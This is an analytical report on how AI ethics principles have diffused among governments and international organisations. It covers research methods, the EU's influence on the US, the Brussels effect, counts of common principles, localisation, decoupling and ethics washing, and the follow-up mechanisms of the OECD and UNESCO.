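Here p is the yearly chance of adoption and e is about 2.718. X stands for conditions inside the country, such as income or the party in power. D measures what other governments have done by the start of the year, such as the share of the country's trading partners that already have the clause. The baseline a can vary by year, so an event that affects everybody, like the release of ChatGPT, can raise every country's chance. The researcher estimates a, b and c from the data. If c is zero, other governments' choices make no difference after accounting for domestic conditions and the year. If c is positive, a country is more likely to adopt the clause when more of those governments have done so.

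A modest yearly difference adds up over time, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country has a 4% chance of adopting a clause each year if none of its neighbours has it, and a 10% chance if one of them does. The chance of adopting within five years is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18.5%, in the first case and 1 − 0.90⁵, or about 41%, in the second. Out of 40 countries of each kind, about 7 in the first group and 16 in the second would be expected to adopt. If D is 1 for a country with an adopting neighbour and 0 otherwise, c is about 0.98.

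A real dataset with these numbers would still not prove copying. Neighbours often resemble each other, so countries near an early adopter may adopt more often because they are also richer or have similar legal systems. Researchers add such features to X to account for this, but they can only add what they have measured.

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, show how much estimates of copying can depend on which other factors a study accounts for. They studied 602 state laws adopted between the 1950s and 2020. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the best predictor that a state would adopt a law was whether nearby states already had it. In the 2000s and 2010s, the best predictor was whether states controlled by the same party had adopted it. When they added measures of voters' opinions and of migration between states, the estimated effect of geographic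 and demographic closeness fell by nearly half, but the estimated effect of party control hardly changed.

DellaVigna and Kim also looked at whether states adopted what their residents needed. The federal government offered to pay nearly all the cost of extending Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. States with more Republican voters adopted the extension later or not at all, although a larger share of their residents would have benefited. This counts against an explanation based on need, but it doesn't show which state copied which. They describe their findings as mostly patterns, not causal estimates.

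There is much less data on AI. Shipan and Volden had more than 34,000 rows of data. Only 95 national AI strategies exist, and governments published nearly all of them within a nine-year period. The model cannot estimate anything from a clause that only one government has adopted, such as Serbia's on animals.

### Shared wording and networks

A principle's wording may contain evidence of copying that adoption dates do not. Text-reuse software breaks documents into short overlapping runs of perhaps five words and looks for runs that appear in more than one document. The researcher removes stock phrases and checks the dates to see which text came first. Scholars have long compared constitutions in this way. Gilardi cites work by Zachary Elkins that found that Portugal's 1822 constitution borrowed heavily from Spain's 1812 constitution.

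A long shared passage is good evidence of copying, but it may not show who copied whom. Two governments with the same sentence may both have taken it from a third document, which is Galton's problem again. Publication dates can mislead, because ministries circulate drafts and hire the same consultants. Translation breaks up matching phrases, so the software will miss copying between, say, a Korean strategy and a French one unless a researcher translates both consistently. A careful drafter can also copy an idea in different words. And a match doesn't show why a government copied a sentence, since it may have done so because it admires the source or because a lender requires it.

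Comparing how governments describe a problem can reveal influence that exact wording doesn't show. *Policy Diffusion*, a study of how US states discussed smoking restrictions, found that some of the arguments used in a state could be predicted from how many states in its diffusion network already had such restrictions. For AI, a researcher could check whether a ministry starts to describe chatbots as a consumer protection problem after its closest partners have legislated on that basis.

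Researchers use network methods to test whether governments tend to adopt a policy soon after other governments to which they are tied, for example by trade, a shared border or membership of the same organisation. The main weakness is homophily, the tendency of similar people or countries to form ties. Gilardi notes that critics have raised this problem with studies in which smoking and obesity seemed to spread between friends. Two friends may both smoke because smokers tend to befriend each other. Likewise, Denmark and Sweden may publish similar AI principles because they have similar institutions, and that similarity may also be why they cooperate closely.

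*Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, a paper by Singh, Dua and Shehu presented at the Political Economy of International Organization conference, uses vocabulary to find clusters of similar AI policy documents. It covers the plans of 53 countries, the EU's documents and those of six organisations in or associated with the UN. Software finds sets of words that tend to occur together, called topics, and estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic.

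One of the 18 topics is prominent in the EU's documents and in those of most member states. Several Latin American countries and Spain share another. China, the United States and Canada each have a topic largely to themselves. Singh and colleagues conclude that the EU and its members influence each other, and that otherwise there is little sign of leading states or UN bodies shaping national plans from above. The World Bank, whose topic appears in the plans of several developing countries, is a partial exception.

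Shared topics are direct evidence that plans are similar, but only indirect evidence of influence. The topic common to EU members also appears in the plans of Singapore, Saudi Arabia, Uganda and India, which could reflect European influence or just the ordinary vocabulary of government programmes. Plans can also cluster because they share a language. The Latin American topic includes the word "axis", apparently because Spanish-language plans call their main themes *ejes*.

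For ethical commitments, a more important limitation is that the software compares whole documents. One new sentence on ethics would barely change the vocabulary of a long strategy, so the method would miss it. The lack of visible UN influence on whole plans is therefore weak evidence that the UN did not influence individual principles.

### Did the EU influence American AI ethics?

Harrison's study instead follows one possible case of influence closely. Harrison compared seven EU documents with eight US federal documents published between January 2018 and August 2023, and also read the OECD's AI Principles and the joint statements of an EU–US trade and technology council. Harrison used process tracing, which involves putting the evidence in chronological order and testing each explanation against it.

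Harrison used three kinds of test. A "hoop test" looks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. A murder suspect with an alibi fails it, but having no alibi doesn't prove guilt. A "smoking-gun test" looks for evidence that strongly supports an explanation, such as the suspect being found at the scene holding the gun, but not finding it doesn't clear the suspect. A "doubly decisive" test would confirm one explanation and rule out the rest, as a clear video of the murder would.

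The hoop test for all four mechanisms was whether the American approach had moved closer to the European one, and Harrison finds that it had. The first US document, an executive order of February 2019, was mainly about American leadership in AI. By January 2023, a federal framework for managing AI risks listed characteristics of "trustworthy" AI that closely matched those in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, and it recommended prioritizing the highest-risk systems. Unlike the AI Act, the framework was voluntary.

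Harrison found no sign of coercion. The learning explanation also failed, because no American document described the EU's approach as a success, although one cited the EU guidelines alongside the OECD principles and an American executive order. Emulation and competition passed the smoking-gun test. US documents justified their principles by appeal to human rights and values, which supported emulation. They also described public trust as necessary for the adoption of AI, and so for economic growth, which supported competition. Neither explanation passed the doubly decisive test, because no document said that the US was following the EU for either reason.

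The study is convincing on convergence but less so on diffusion. A government that had never read the EU guidelines could have appealed to human rights or argued that people won't use technology they distrust, so neither argument is conclusive evidence of copying. The dates don't help much either. The American order of February 2019 already stressed public trust, two months after an EU plan introduced the term "trustworthy AI" and two months before the EU guidelines appeared.

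The EU and the United States also endorsed the OECD principles in May 2019. Harrison infers that the EU substantially influenced those principles, partly from a European Commission paper that describes the EU as closely involved in drafting them. If so, European ideas may have reached Washington through the OECD, but American officials took part in the OECD's work too. The two governments later negotiated a joint list of AI terms. Negotiation doesn't fit any of the four mechanisms well, because Simmons and colleagues describe diffusion as typically uncoordinated. Harrison acknowledges that official documents may not reveal motives and that a study of two parties can miss the influence of others.

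### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's influence on rules outside its borders. Harrison describes two forms. In the de facto effect, companies that must meet EU rules to sell in Europe apply the same standards worldwide. In the de jure effect, governments pass laws resembling the EU's. Bradford expects governments to do this more often where they have no law of their own on the subject. The usual example is the EU's data protection regulation, and many people expected the AI Act to have a similar influence.

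There is some evidence of a de jure effect. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a tracker last updated in May 2026, states that the AI Act's risk-based approach and ethical guidelines have influenced legislation in Morocco, Peru and Türkiye. It describes Brazil's main AI bill as inspired by the Act. Brazil's Senate approved the bill in December 2024, four months after the Act entered into force, and the tracker records later hearings in the lower house but no final vote. Bills in Chile and Colombia also classify AI systems by risk, though the tracker doesn't attribute this to the EU.

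These cases suggest influence, but they don't show how far it goes. The Inter-Parliamentary Union doesn't compare the texts to support its statement. Risk-based regulation is a general idea that also appears in the American framework, so finding it in a bill is weak evidence of influence unless the categories, definitions or duties match too. Brazil's bill is the strongest case because the tracker names the Act as a model for it.

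There is little evidence of a de jure effect in the countries with the most advanced AI companies. During the period Harrison studied, the US moved closer to European principles without passing a comparable law. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. The non-EU countries in Schwab and colleagues' study have not copied the Act's requirement that developers evaluate general-purpose models. The EU's approach to classifying risk seems to have spread further than the duties in the Act.

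Influence is uneven even inside the EU, which has more power over member governments than any other regional body. Faveri and Bhasin compared each country's AI strategy with its region's. EU members' strategies align strongly with the Union's on economic and regulatory matters but diverge on human-centred principles such as diversity and inclusion. The closest match between a region and its countries was in the African Union, which, unlike the EU, can't impose directly applicable law. Similarity to a regional strategy is therefore a poor measure of coercion. It may also arise because the regional strategy drew on existing national ones.

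The de facto effect of the AI Act is harder to judge, partly because some of its duties are so recent. Whether a firm applies a European rule everywhere depends largely on the cost of keeping a separate version for Europe. A chatbot company can tell only its European users that they are talking to a machine, because its software can usually detect where a user is. Changes to how it trains or documents a model are harder to limit to Europe, because building a second model for the rest of the world would usually be expensive. The Act's rules on building models will therefore probably spread through companies more readily than its rules on informing users. Researchers can now test this by comparing the information the same product gives users inside and outside the EU.

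## Which AI principles have spread, and do countries mean the same by them?

Governments have adopted much the same ethical terms. Nearly every national AI strategy available in English mentions ethical use, and privacy, transparency and fairness recur on every continent, but human rights and dignity appear in fewer than half of the strategies. Researchers have been counting such principles since 2019, but their counts show only which words have spread. Governments can define the same word differently, or adopt it without acting on it.

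### The counts from 2019 to 2023

Organisations published so many AI principles in 2018 that researchers began to compare them. Jessica Fjeld, who led one of these studies, recalls that she seemed to hear of a new set every other day (*Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, Berkman Klein Center, 2020). She recognised the recurring vocabulary but couldn't tell how similar the documents were.

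Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, up to 23 April 2019. One researcher tagged the relevant passages, and two then sorted the tags into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 60 each, privacy in 47, dignity in 13 and solidarity in six.

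Two other studies from the same period used smaller samples. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 22 guidelines chosen for their prominence in international debate. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) examined 36 documents and grouped their principles into eight themes. The table gives the share of documents in which each study found each of four common principles.

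| Principle | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Hagendorff (22 documents) | Fjeld and colleagues (36 documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 68% | 94% |
| Fairness | 81% | 77% | 100% |
| Accountability or responsibility | 71% | 77% | 97% |
| Privacy | 56% | 77% | 97% |

The share of documents that mention privacy ranges from just over half to nearly all across studies. These percentages depend heavily on which documents the researchers picked, and also on how broadly they defined each category. Jobin and colleagues' "justice and fairness", for example, covers accessibility, diversity and the right to challenge a decision as well as avoiding bias. More concrete measures were much rarer, and only four of the 22 guidelines Hagendorff reviewed included certification for AI products.

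*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) has the largest of these samples, with 200 documents from 37 countries in five languages. Each team member coded a share of the documents, and one person then reviewed all the coding. They sorted the principles into 17 groups. The most common were much the same as before, along with reliability and safety, which appeared in 78% of documents. The top five were identical in Europe and North America, but in Asia the principle of doing good and avoiding harm replaced accountability. About 98% of the documents proposed guidelines without legal force. Even among government documents, fewer than one in five proposed anything binding.

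Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, used software to search 100 documents and websites for strings such as "transparen" and "responsib". They found 521 occurrences of principles, 167 of them in American texts. A high count mostly reflects how much a country's organisations have published. The study's list of 29 countries includes both the Netherlands and Amsterdam.

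### National strategies in 2026

Governments wrote only about a quarter of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues studied, and 18 of the 84 that Jobin and colleagues studied. Companies, universities and charities wrote most of the others, so these studies are weak evidence of how many states have accepted a principle.

The best current evidence on which principles have spread is Faveri and Bhasin's study of 74 English-language strategies. They drew up a list of goals, approaches and principles from the strategies, then reread each strategy and recorded which items it contained. The most common item is support for national AI research, an approach found in 71 strategies. Ethical AI use comes next among the principles and approaches, with 68. Becoming a leader in AI is a goal in 59 strategies, but human rights are a goal in only 23 and national security in 15. Respect for human dignity appears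 in fewer than 35, as does diversity and inclusion. Faveri and Bhasin call this "divergence within convergence", meaning that governments share general language but differ over the commitments that would give it substance.

Haidar (2026), in *Ethics Without Teeth?*, examines how closely national principles match those of nine "major global actors", including the OECD, the G7 and the EU. The study covers 54 declarations published between 2017 and 2025, of which Haidar classes 45 as national. One researcher copied the principles listed in each document and recorded each as present or absent. Haidar then took the ten principles that most of the global texts share and checked whether most documents in Europe, the Americas, Africa and Asia also included them.

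Societal well-being, accountability, fairness and privacy were common in all four regions. Transparency, environmental well-being and security were common in three, inclusion and safety in two, and autonomy only in Africa. Some principles were common in a region but not in the global texts, and most of these were economic. They included economic development in the Americas, open data in Asia, and the promotion of research and innovation in Africa and Europe.

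Haidar's abstract misleadingly describes the first four principles as universally adopted, at "100%". The figure means that more than half of the documents in each region contain the principle, so a principle missing from almost half of all documents could still be listed at 100%. Privacy is listed at 100% although Haidar found it in exactly half of the European documents. The regional percentages are nearly all multiples of an eighth, which suggests about eight documents per region, so one document could move a region's figure by about 12 points. The appendix lists 42 declarations, not 54. Some "national" entries are not government policy. Canada's, for example, is the Montréal Declaration, which a university wrote.

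The study is still useful for its lists, which show what each text contains, but its percentages can't support fine comparisons between regions.

### What a count cannot show

Language limits all of these samples. Faveri and Bhasin say they excluded 11 strategies written in other languages, but their appendix marks 20. Six of the 20 are Spanish-language strategies from Latin America, so the region's principles are underrepresented in their results. Corrêa and colleagues worked in five languages but found only one document from Africa and one from India.

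Scoring a principle as present or absent also gives a strategy that mentions privacy once the same mark as one that sets up a regulator and pays for its staff. "Ethical AI Use" is especially broad, because Faveri and Bhasin place ten narrower items under it, including privacy, transparency, dignity and explainability. Two strategies can both count towards the 68 without sharing any of the ten.

The figure of 68 seems to put ethical use just past the tipping-point threshold of about 64 states. But it represents fewer than 68 governments, because Faveri and Bhasin counted the old and new versions separately when a government had updated its strategy.

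Changes over time are even harder to interpret. The sample contains 18 strategies from 2019 but only five from 2022, and the charts show raw totals for each year. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge that raw totals can mislead, and that percentages would be no better with so few strategies a year. They still conclude that convergence sped up after 2020 and that this reflects cumulative adoption. Their data cannot establish that cumulative adoption explains the change, because they did not test whether one government's choice affected another's.

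The most serious limitation of these counts for tracking new commitments is their categories. Corrêa and colleagues created a category only if more than ten documents supported it, and their definition of sustainability includes the well-being of non-human life, so a clause like Serbia's on animals would count as another mention of sustainability. Such counts can track a principle once it is common, but finding the second or third government to adopt a new one requires reading the texts.

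### Why human rights language has spread less

Faveri and Bhasin's list includes human rights twice, once among a strategy's goals and once among the principles under ethical AI use. The 23 strategies are those with human rights as a goal, so they may not include the strategy of a government that promises to respect rights while pursuing economic growth.

The principles a country seems to hold depend on which texts a researcher reads. In Haidar's appendix, the phrase "human rights" appears in the entries for Chile, Argentina, Mexico, Ghana and Nigeria, and in a shared entry for Egypt, Senegal and Tunisia, but in none for a European or Asian country. Its absence doesn't show that those countries reject the idea. Japan's entry has only the keyword "human-centricity", yet the text behind it, the government's 2019 Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, rules out uses of AI that infringe the fundamental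 rights guaranteed by the constitution and international standards. Germany's entry does not mention dignity, but the first article of the German constitution makes human dignity inviolable, and German officials may have seen no need to repeat that in an AI strategy.

Constitutions probably don't explain the whole gap, though. Most governments write these strategies to attract investment and train workers, and officials in an economics ministry have little reason to put rights at the centre. Unlike most AI principles, human rights also primarily bind the state. A ministry can support transparency and expect companies to do the explaining, but a commitment to human rights invites questions about its own use of facial recognition or welfare algorithms. This is an inference, since neither study asked officials why they left rights out.

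Global Partners Digital (2021), which reviewed national AI strategies from a rights perspective, advised governments to set out specific steps for protecting human rights, add incentives or requirements for companies, and give people a way to complain and obtain a remedy. Some of the 23 strategies may mention human rights but do none of these things, and a count of mentions would not show this.

### The same word with different content

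Jobin and colleagues found that the documents in their sample differed on what principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to carry them out. Transparency was the most common principle and one of the least settled. Some documents called for organisations to disclose their source code, and others called for information about data, a system's limits, who is responsible for it, or how much the organisation had invested in AI. The proposed methods partly reflected the writers' interests. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions.

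The meaning of fairness also varies. Corrêa and colleagues compare a paper by the Internet Society, in which fairness means that AI provides social and economic opportunities for all, with principles from New Zealand's AI Forum, in which it means that AI systems do not unjustly harm people. A company could satisfy the New Zealand version by checking its recruitment software for bias, but the Internet Society's version would also require somebody to make sure poorer communities benefit from the technology.

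Two governments can even draw nearly opposite conclusions from the same principle, and a table of principles would not show the difference. Corrêa and colleagues repeat an example from Fjeld's study, which compared the treatment of privacy in two 2018 documents, a Chinese white paper on AI standards and an Indian discussion paper. On their reading, the Chinese paper allows AI to gather more information about people than they have agreed to share, while the Indian paper calls for a mass effort to make the public aware enough to give meaningful consent. Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries* reports that India's plan also makes "proper and informed consent" a condition for sharing anonymised data.

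"Human-centred" is probably the vaguest of the popular terms, because almost any government would describe its policy that way. Four official texts show what it can mean.

- **EU.** The 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, by an expert group that the European Commission appointed, describe AI as a means to "increase human flourishing". Their first requirement is human agency and oversight. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of AI governance frameworks, identifies dignity, fundamental rights and democratic values as their priorities.
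- **Japan.** The Social Principles also protect individual rights, but they combine this with education, fair competition and innovation. The person at the centre is someone with rights and also someone who needs the skills to take part in an economy that uses AI.
- **China.** The government's 2019 governance principles for a new generation of AI begin with harmony and friendliness to people, and make the well-being of humankind the aim of AI development. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* finds more emphasis there on collective welfare and national interests than on the individual.
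- **Chile.** The 2021 national policy has four cross-cutting principles, which Tidjon and Khomh list. One of them joins people's well-being, respect for human rights and security in a single phrase, with no indication of which comes first if they conflict.

The texts differ in more practical ways on transparency. Under the EU guidelines, developers should keep records that make a decision traceable, explain the decision, and tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. Japan's principles call for explanations suited to the situation, covering matters such as the use of AI and how its operator obtained the data. Under the clause on safety and controllability in the Chinese principles, systems should gradually become transparent, reliable and open to supervision. That clause doesn't specify who should receive an explanation, although a separate clause on privacy protects people's right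 to know. A developer could largely meet the Chinese wording by opening its system to a regulator, but would also have to inform users to meet the European wording.

Calling this a clash between individualist Europe and collectivist China would be an exaggeration, because Chinese researchers know the European texts well. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, a study of Chinese academic writing, found 110 publications that referred to ethical guidelines. Of these, 43 referred to the EU's data protection regulation and 40 to its ethics guidelines, but only 28 to guidelines from the Chinese government. China's officials could therefore have used the European wording, and some of the differences are probably deliberate.

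### Localisation

The political scientist Amitav Acharya introduced the idea of localisation in 2004 to describe responses that fall between accepting a foreign norm and rejecting it. Localisation means reworking the norm to fit local beliefs and institutions. Earlier research had concentrated on international campaigners who persuaded governments to accept a norm largely unchanged. Acharya argued that much of a norm's spread depends on local officials and thinkers, who look for a foreign idea that could strengthen something they already believe in, drop the parts that clash with it, and attach the rest to an existing local norm.

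His main case was South-East Asia in the 1990s. Governments there took up the European idea of "common security" after adapting it to their own practice of informal consultation. They resisted humanitarian intervention because they could not reconcile it with their rule against interfering in each other's affairs. By the same reasoning, whether a country adopts an AI principle depends partly on whether it already has a norm to which officials can attach that principle.

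The ethical principles in Indonesia's AI strategy, as Haidar lists them, combine the OECD's principles with Pancasila, the official state philosophy. Pancasila has five parts: belief in one God, a just and civilised humanity, national unity, democracy guided by consultation, and social justice for all Indonesians. An Indonesian official can defend fairness in AI as an application of social justice, which Indonesians learn about at school, rather than as a foreign import. Kenya's 2025 strategy similarly includes "cultural preservation and contextualization" among its principles, alongside more familiar ones such as transparency and accountability.

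Zambia's strategy instead commits to the African Union's AI strategy, UNESCO's recommendation and the OECD's principles, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *African countries are racing to create AI strategies*. Adopting whole frameworks by reference is quick and gives Zambia the same wording as many other countries, but it leaves Zambian officials to work out later what the frameworks require of them.

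A mention of local values does not prove localisation. Indonesia's text might list the OECD principles and Pancasila side by side without either affecting the other. To show localisation, a researcher would have to find that the duty had changed, such as a requirement that Indonesian developers consider a religious community's interests when they test a system for fairness.

Haidar prefers a looser idea from the political scientist Carla Winston, the "norm cluster". It treats AI ethics as a family of related problems, values and behaviours, and a government takes part by adopting a combination that others accept as close enough. This describes the data well, because the 42 listed declarations clearly belong together although hardly any two are alike. It is less helpful for tracing a particular commitment. If almost any mixture of values counts, a researcher cannot tell whether Kenya and Japan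 have adopted the same norm or only taken up the same topic. The stricter test, which compares who must do what, is better for that purpose, and by that test localisation can turn one norm into several.

### Decoupling

Decoupling means adopting a principle on paper without putting it into practice. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan developed the idea in 1977 to explain why organisations have formal rules that hardly affect their daily work. Organisations adopt the expected rules because they need to look modern and responsible to their funders and regulators. Governments are under similar pressure, since a national AI strategy without an ethics chapter looks careless once dozens of others have one.

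Shehu and Onunwa (2025) find in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* that many African governments put ethics language in policy documents but rarely turn it into binding rules or institutional practice. Thirty-five African countries have data protection laws, but few have rules specific to AI or regulators with the technical ability to audit an algorithm. So even within one country, privacy often has a statute behind it, while fairness and transparency in AI systems usually don't.

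Faveri and Bhasin suggest that African strategies match the African Union's so closely because governments with little AI expertise draw heavily on its text. If they are right, the governments whose strategies agree most closely on paper may be the least able to carry them out, so similar wording would be a poor guide to similar practice.

The gap also exists outside Africa. Tidjon and Khomh found principles in documents from 29 countries but "implementations" from only 14. They define the term broadly, since 26 of the 121 implementations are themselves guidelines and only 20 are laws or regulations. Haidar sorts declarations into three tiers. "Declarative" ethics has no means of implementation, "procedural" ethics adds tools such as impact assessments without legal force, and "institutionalised" ethics has binding rules and an authority that can punish breaches. Most of the 54 declarations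 are declarative.

These tiers measure enforceability, though, and a government can carry out a principle that nobody can enforce. Canada's assessment tool for government algorithms is in Haidar's procedural tier, but officials who use it are putting a principle into practice. It has 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation, and the score determines which safeguards are required, such as peer review or human oversight. Conversely, a law is decoupled from practice if no authority applies it. Demonstrating decoupling requires evidence of what ministries and companies do, which none of the studies that count principles collected.

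### Is it ethics washing?

Critics often accuse governments and companies of "ethics washing", or using ethical language to appear responsible while avoiding real constraints. The accusation first became common in discussions of industry. Jobin and colleagues noted in 2019 that critics suspected companies of promoting soft principles to escape regulation. Faveri and Bhasin extend the concern to states and warn that strategies with ethical language but no follow-through may erode public trust.

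Luke Munn makes one of the harshest versions of the argument in a 2023 article that Haidar reviews. He calls AI principles meaningless because people dispute what terms like fairness require, isolated because the industry and the universities that train its staff largely ignore ethics, and toothless because nothing happens to those who break them. He concludes that they are "a dangerous distraction" that takes money and attention from more effective work.

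Decoupling and ethics washing can look the same from outside, but they differ in motive. A government may fail to act on a principle because it lacks money, staff or a majority in parliament, and may regret this, whereas ethics washing implies that the failure suits it. In *What Explains Governments Interest in Artificial Intelligence?*, Fatima, Desouza and colleagues offer a way to distinguish the two. They treat national plans as signals and classify what governments write about subjects such as algorithmic ethics by whether the signal is intentional and whether it is true. Ethics washing is a deliberate, false signal. A researcher can seldom tell it from an honest promise that the government later fails to keep by reading the text of a strategy. Faveri and Bhasin's evidence consists entirely of such texts, so it shows that many commitments are thin, but not that governments intended to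 deceive anyone.

The main reply to the charge is that even insincere words can be useful, because they give campaigners something to cite, as the Soviet signature on the Helsinki Final Act did. An AI strategy could do the same. If a government has promised transparent AI, a journalist can ask why it won't disclose which algorithm decides benefit claims, and the minister can't easily answer that transparency is unimportant. Without the promise, the journalist would first have to argue that transparency matters.

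Campaigners can hold a government to its AI commitments only if people can read them. Shehu and Onunwa report that many African strategies remain invisible to the public, with little consultation and few published updates. Faveri and Bhasin list ten countries, including Algeria, Croatia and Ghana, whose strategies they could not access. Campaigners also need the freedom to criticise the government, and the government has to care about the criticism.

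The promise also has to be definite enough for someone to show that the government broke it. "Ethical AI" is too vague for that. Human rights language is much more useful to campaigners, because treaties and courts have worked out what many rights require. If a strategy uses that language, campaigners can connect an opaque benefits algorithm to the right to a fair hearing, and in many countries they can take the complaint to court. The reply is therefore strongest for the 23 strategies that make human rights a goal, and much weaker for the others.

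## What part did international organisations play?

Several governments took their ethical vocabulary from lists they had helped to write in international organisations. The two most important are the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, and the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Neither is legally binding, but both organisations have set up ways to ask governments what they have done to apply the principles they accepted.

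### The OECD principles

Many lists of AI principles already existed when the OECD started work on its own, but governments had no common text to sign. In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to form an expert group. According to the background section of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's paper into a draft recommendation, which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019. The OECD's Council works by consensus, so any member could have blocked the recommendation.

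The drafting history doesn't attribute individual clauses, so it is hard to say who contributed what to the text. *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019), published by the American privacy organisation EPIC, credits civil society groups, including one of EPIC's own projects, with a key role. Harrison, as described earlier, infers that the EU had substantial influence.

Half of the OECD text consists of principles for everyone involved with AI, covering inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. The other half tells governments to invest in research, build digital infrastructure, adapt their regulation, train workers and cooperate internationally. Nearly all the ethical content was already common in the documents that Jobin and colleagues counted, so the OECD mostly selected from existing ideas. The economic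 half probably made the text more attractive to the ministries that write national strategies.

The OECD (2019) announced 42 signatories: its 36 members at the time and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Only Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine had joined them by December 2023, bringing the total to 46. The EU's adherence raised it to 47 by the time of the 2024 revision (OECD, 2024). This was still well below the 64 states at which Finnemore and Sikkink would expect a norm to tip.

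The OECD's 2024 revision added clauses on misinformation, the misuse of AI, and mechanisms to override, repair or shut down systems that risk causing undue harm. The OECD explained that it also named environmental sustainability explicitly because the subject had become considerably more important since 2019. The revision kept every principle, although it replaced "human-centred values" in one heading with the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. A revision can evidently add a new commitment to the common list, but every member has to accept it, and many governments already cared about the subjects added in 2024.

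### The G20 and UNESCO

In June 2019 the G20, a forum of large economies, accepted AI principles drawn from the OECD's. This mattered because China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa belong to the G20 but had not signed the OECD text. The G20 version kept the OECD's statement that those who develop and operate AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The Chinese and Saudi governments probably did not intend to change much as a result. The principles were non-binding, and the leaders only "welcomed" them, although some OECD documents use the stronger word "endorsed".

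UNESCO's text took longer and involved more countries. A group of experts wrote a first version in 2020 and revised it after a public consultation, according to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). UNESCO then sent the revised version to member states for written comments. The consultation included public discussions with 611 participants from more than 54 countries, according to CIDOB's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The AI institute Mila and a laboratory at the Université de Montréal led these discussions. The same university had developed the Montréal Declaration, so ideas from that text could have reached UNESCO's through them.

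Governments negotiated the wording of UNESCO's Recommendation in April and June 2021. The *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) records delegates from 102 member states and 49 observers, one of which was the United States. In November all 193 members adopted the Recommendation by acclamation, without a vote.

The 193 members that adopted the Recommendation were more than four times the number of countries that had signed the OECD principles. This does not amount to a norm cascade. Only about half of the members had sent anyone to the negotiations, and the rest adopted the text by not objecting to it. Members also accepted the Recommendation as a package, so the figure of 193 is weak evidence of support for any one clause.

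The UNESCO text covers much more than the OECD's. Its preamble refers to AI's effects on ecosystems and the human mind, and a later passage mentions animal welfare, which the next section discusses. Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI* highlights the text's bans on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but the recommendation is not legally binding. China was among the states that adopted it in 2021, when the United States was not a UNESCO member. The United States rejoined in 2023 and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

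### How the organisations follow up

Neither organisation can punish a government that ignores its principles. They can ask what it has done, publish the answer and offer help.

The OECD's own digital policy committee has the formal duty to report to the Council, within five years of the latest revision and at least every ten years after that. Twice a year, the OECD also invites a contact person in each country to fill in a survey on new AI policies, and it publishes the answers in a database. In a report to ministers, the OECD (2024) counted 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions in January 2024, and the database now covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Cambodia's contact person submitted one entry, *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), in May 2026, and an OECD analyst updated it in July. Cambodia was not among the signatories in 2024, so the survey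 is not limited to countries that accepted the principles.

The OECD also conducts peer reviews, in which governments examine one another's policies and publish recommendations. In April 2024 it was preparing AI reviews of Germany and Egypt. However, around the same time some signatories told the OECD that it should set up mechanisms to monitor progress on the principles, which suggests they considered the existing ones insufficient.

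UNESCO's main tool is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a questionnaire about a country's ability to apply the Recommendation. Member states asked for it because they were at very different stages. In Chile, UNESCO worked with the government and a consultancy for a year, then published a report with proposals for updating the national AI policy. It described this as part of its work with more than fifty countries. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) covers India's assessment, one of the most recent. A government has to agree to an assessment and faces no penalty for disregarding the advice, so any pressure to follow it comes mostly from publication.

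The UN Development Programme also completed 26 national AI assessments between 2024 and 2026 and had ten more under way, according to its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026). A ministry with a handful of AI specialists could end up answering questions from two parts of the UN as well as the OECD's survey.

### Evidence of effect

By January 2024, 41 of the 46 countries that had signed the OECD principles had a national AI strategy. This is weak evidence of the OECD's influence, because strategies also became more common among countries that never signed.

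Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that their strategies draw on its AI principles, and Denmark and Ireland used the principles in guidelines for the public sector. These are governments' own accounts, given to the organisation that wrote the principles and was assessing their success. In the same exercise, some governments found the principles too general to turn into practical measures, and others lacked money or technical knowledge. Participation was low on some questions, with seventeen responses on the opportunities AI offers and seven on its risks.

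The best evidence of international organisations' influence is a shared definition of an AI system. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, uses almost the same wording. Both describe a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The wording is too similar to be a coincidence. The Council of Europe's convention on AI also uses the definition.

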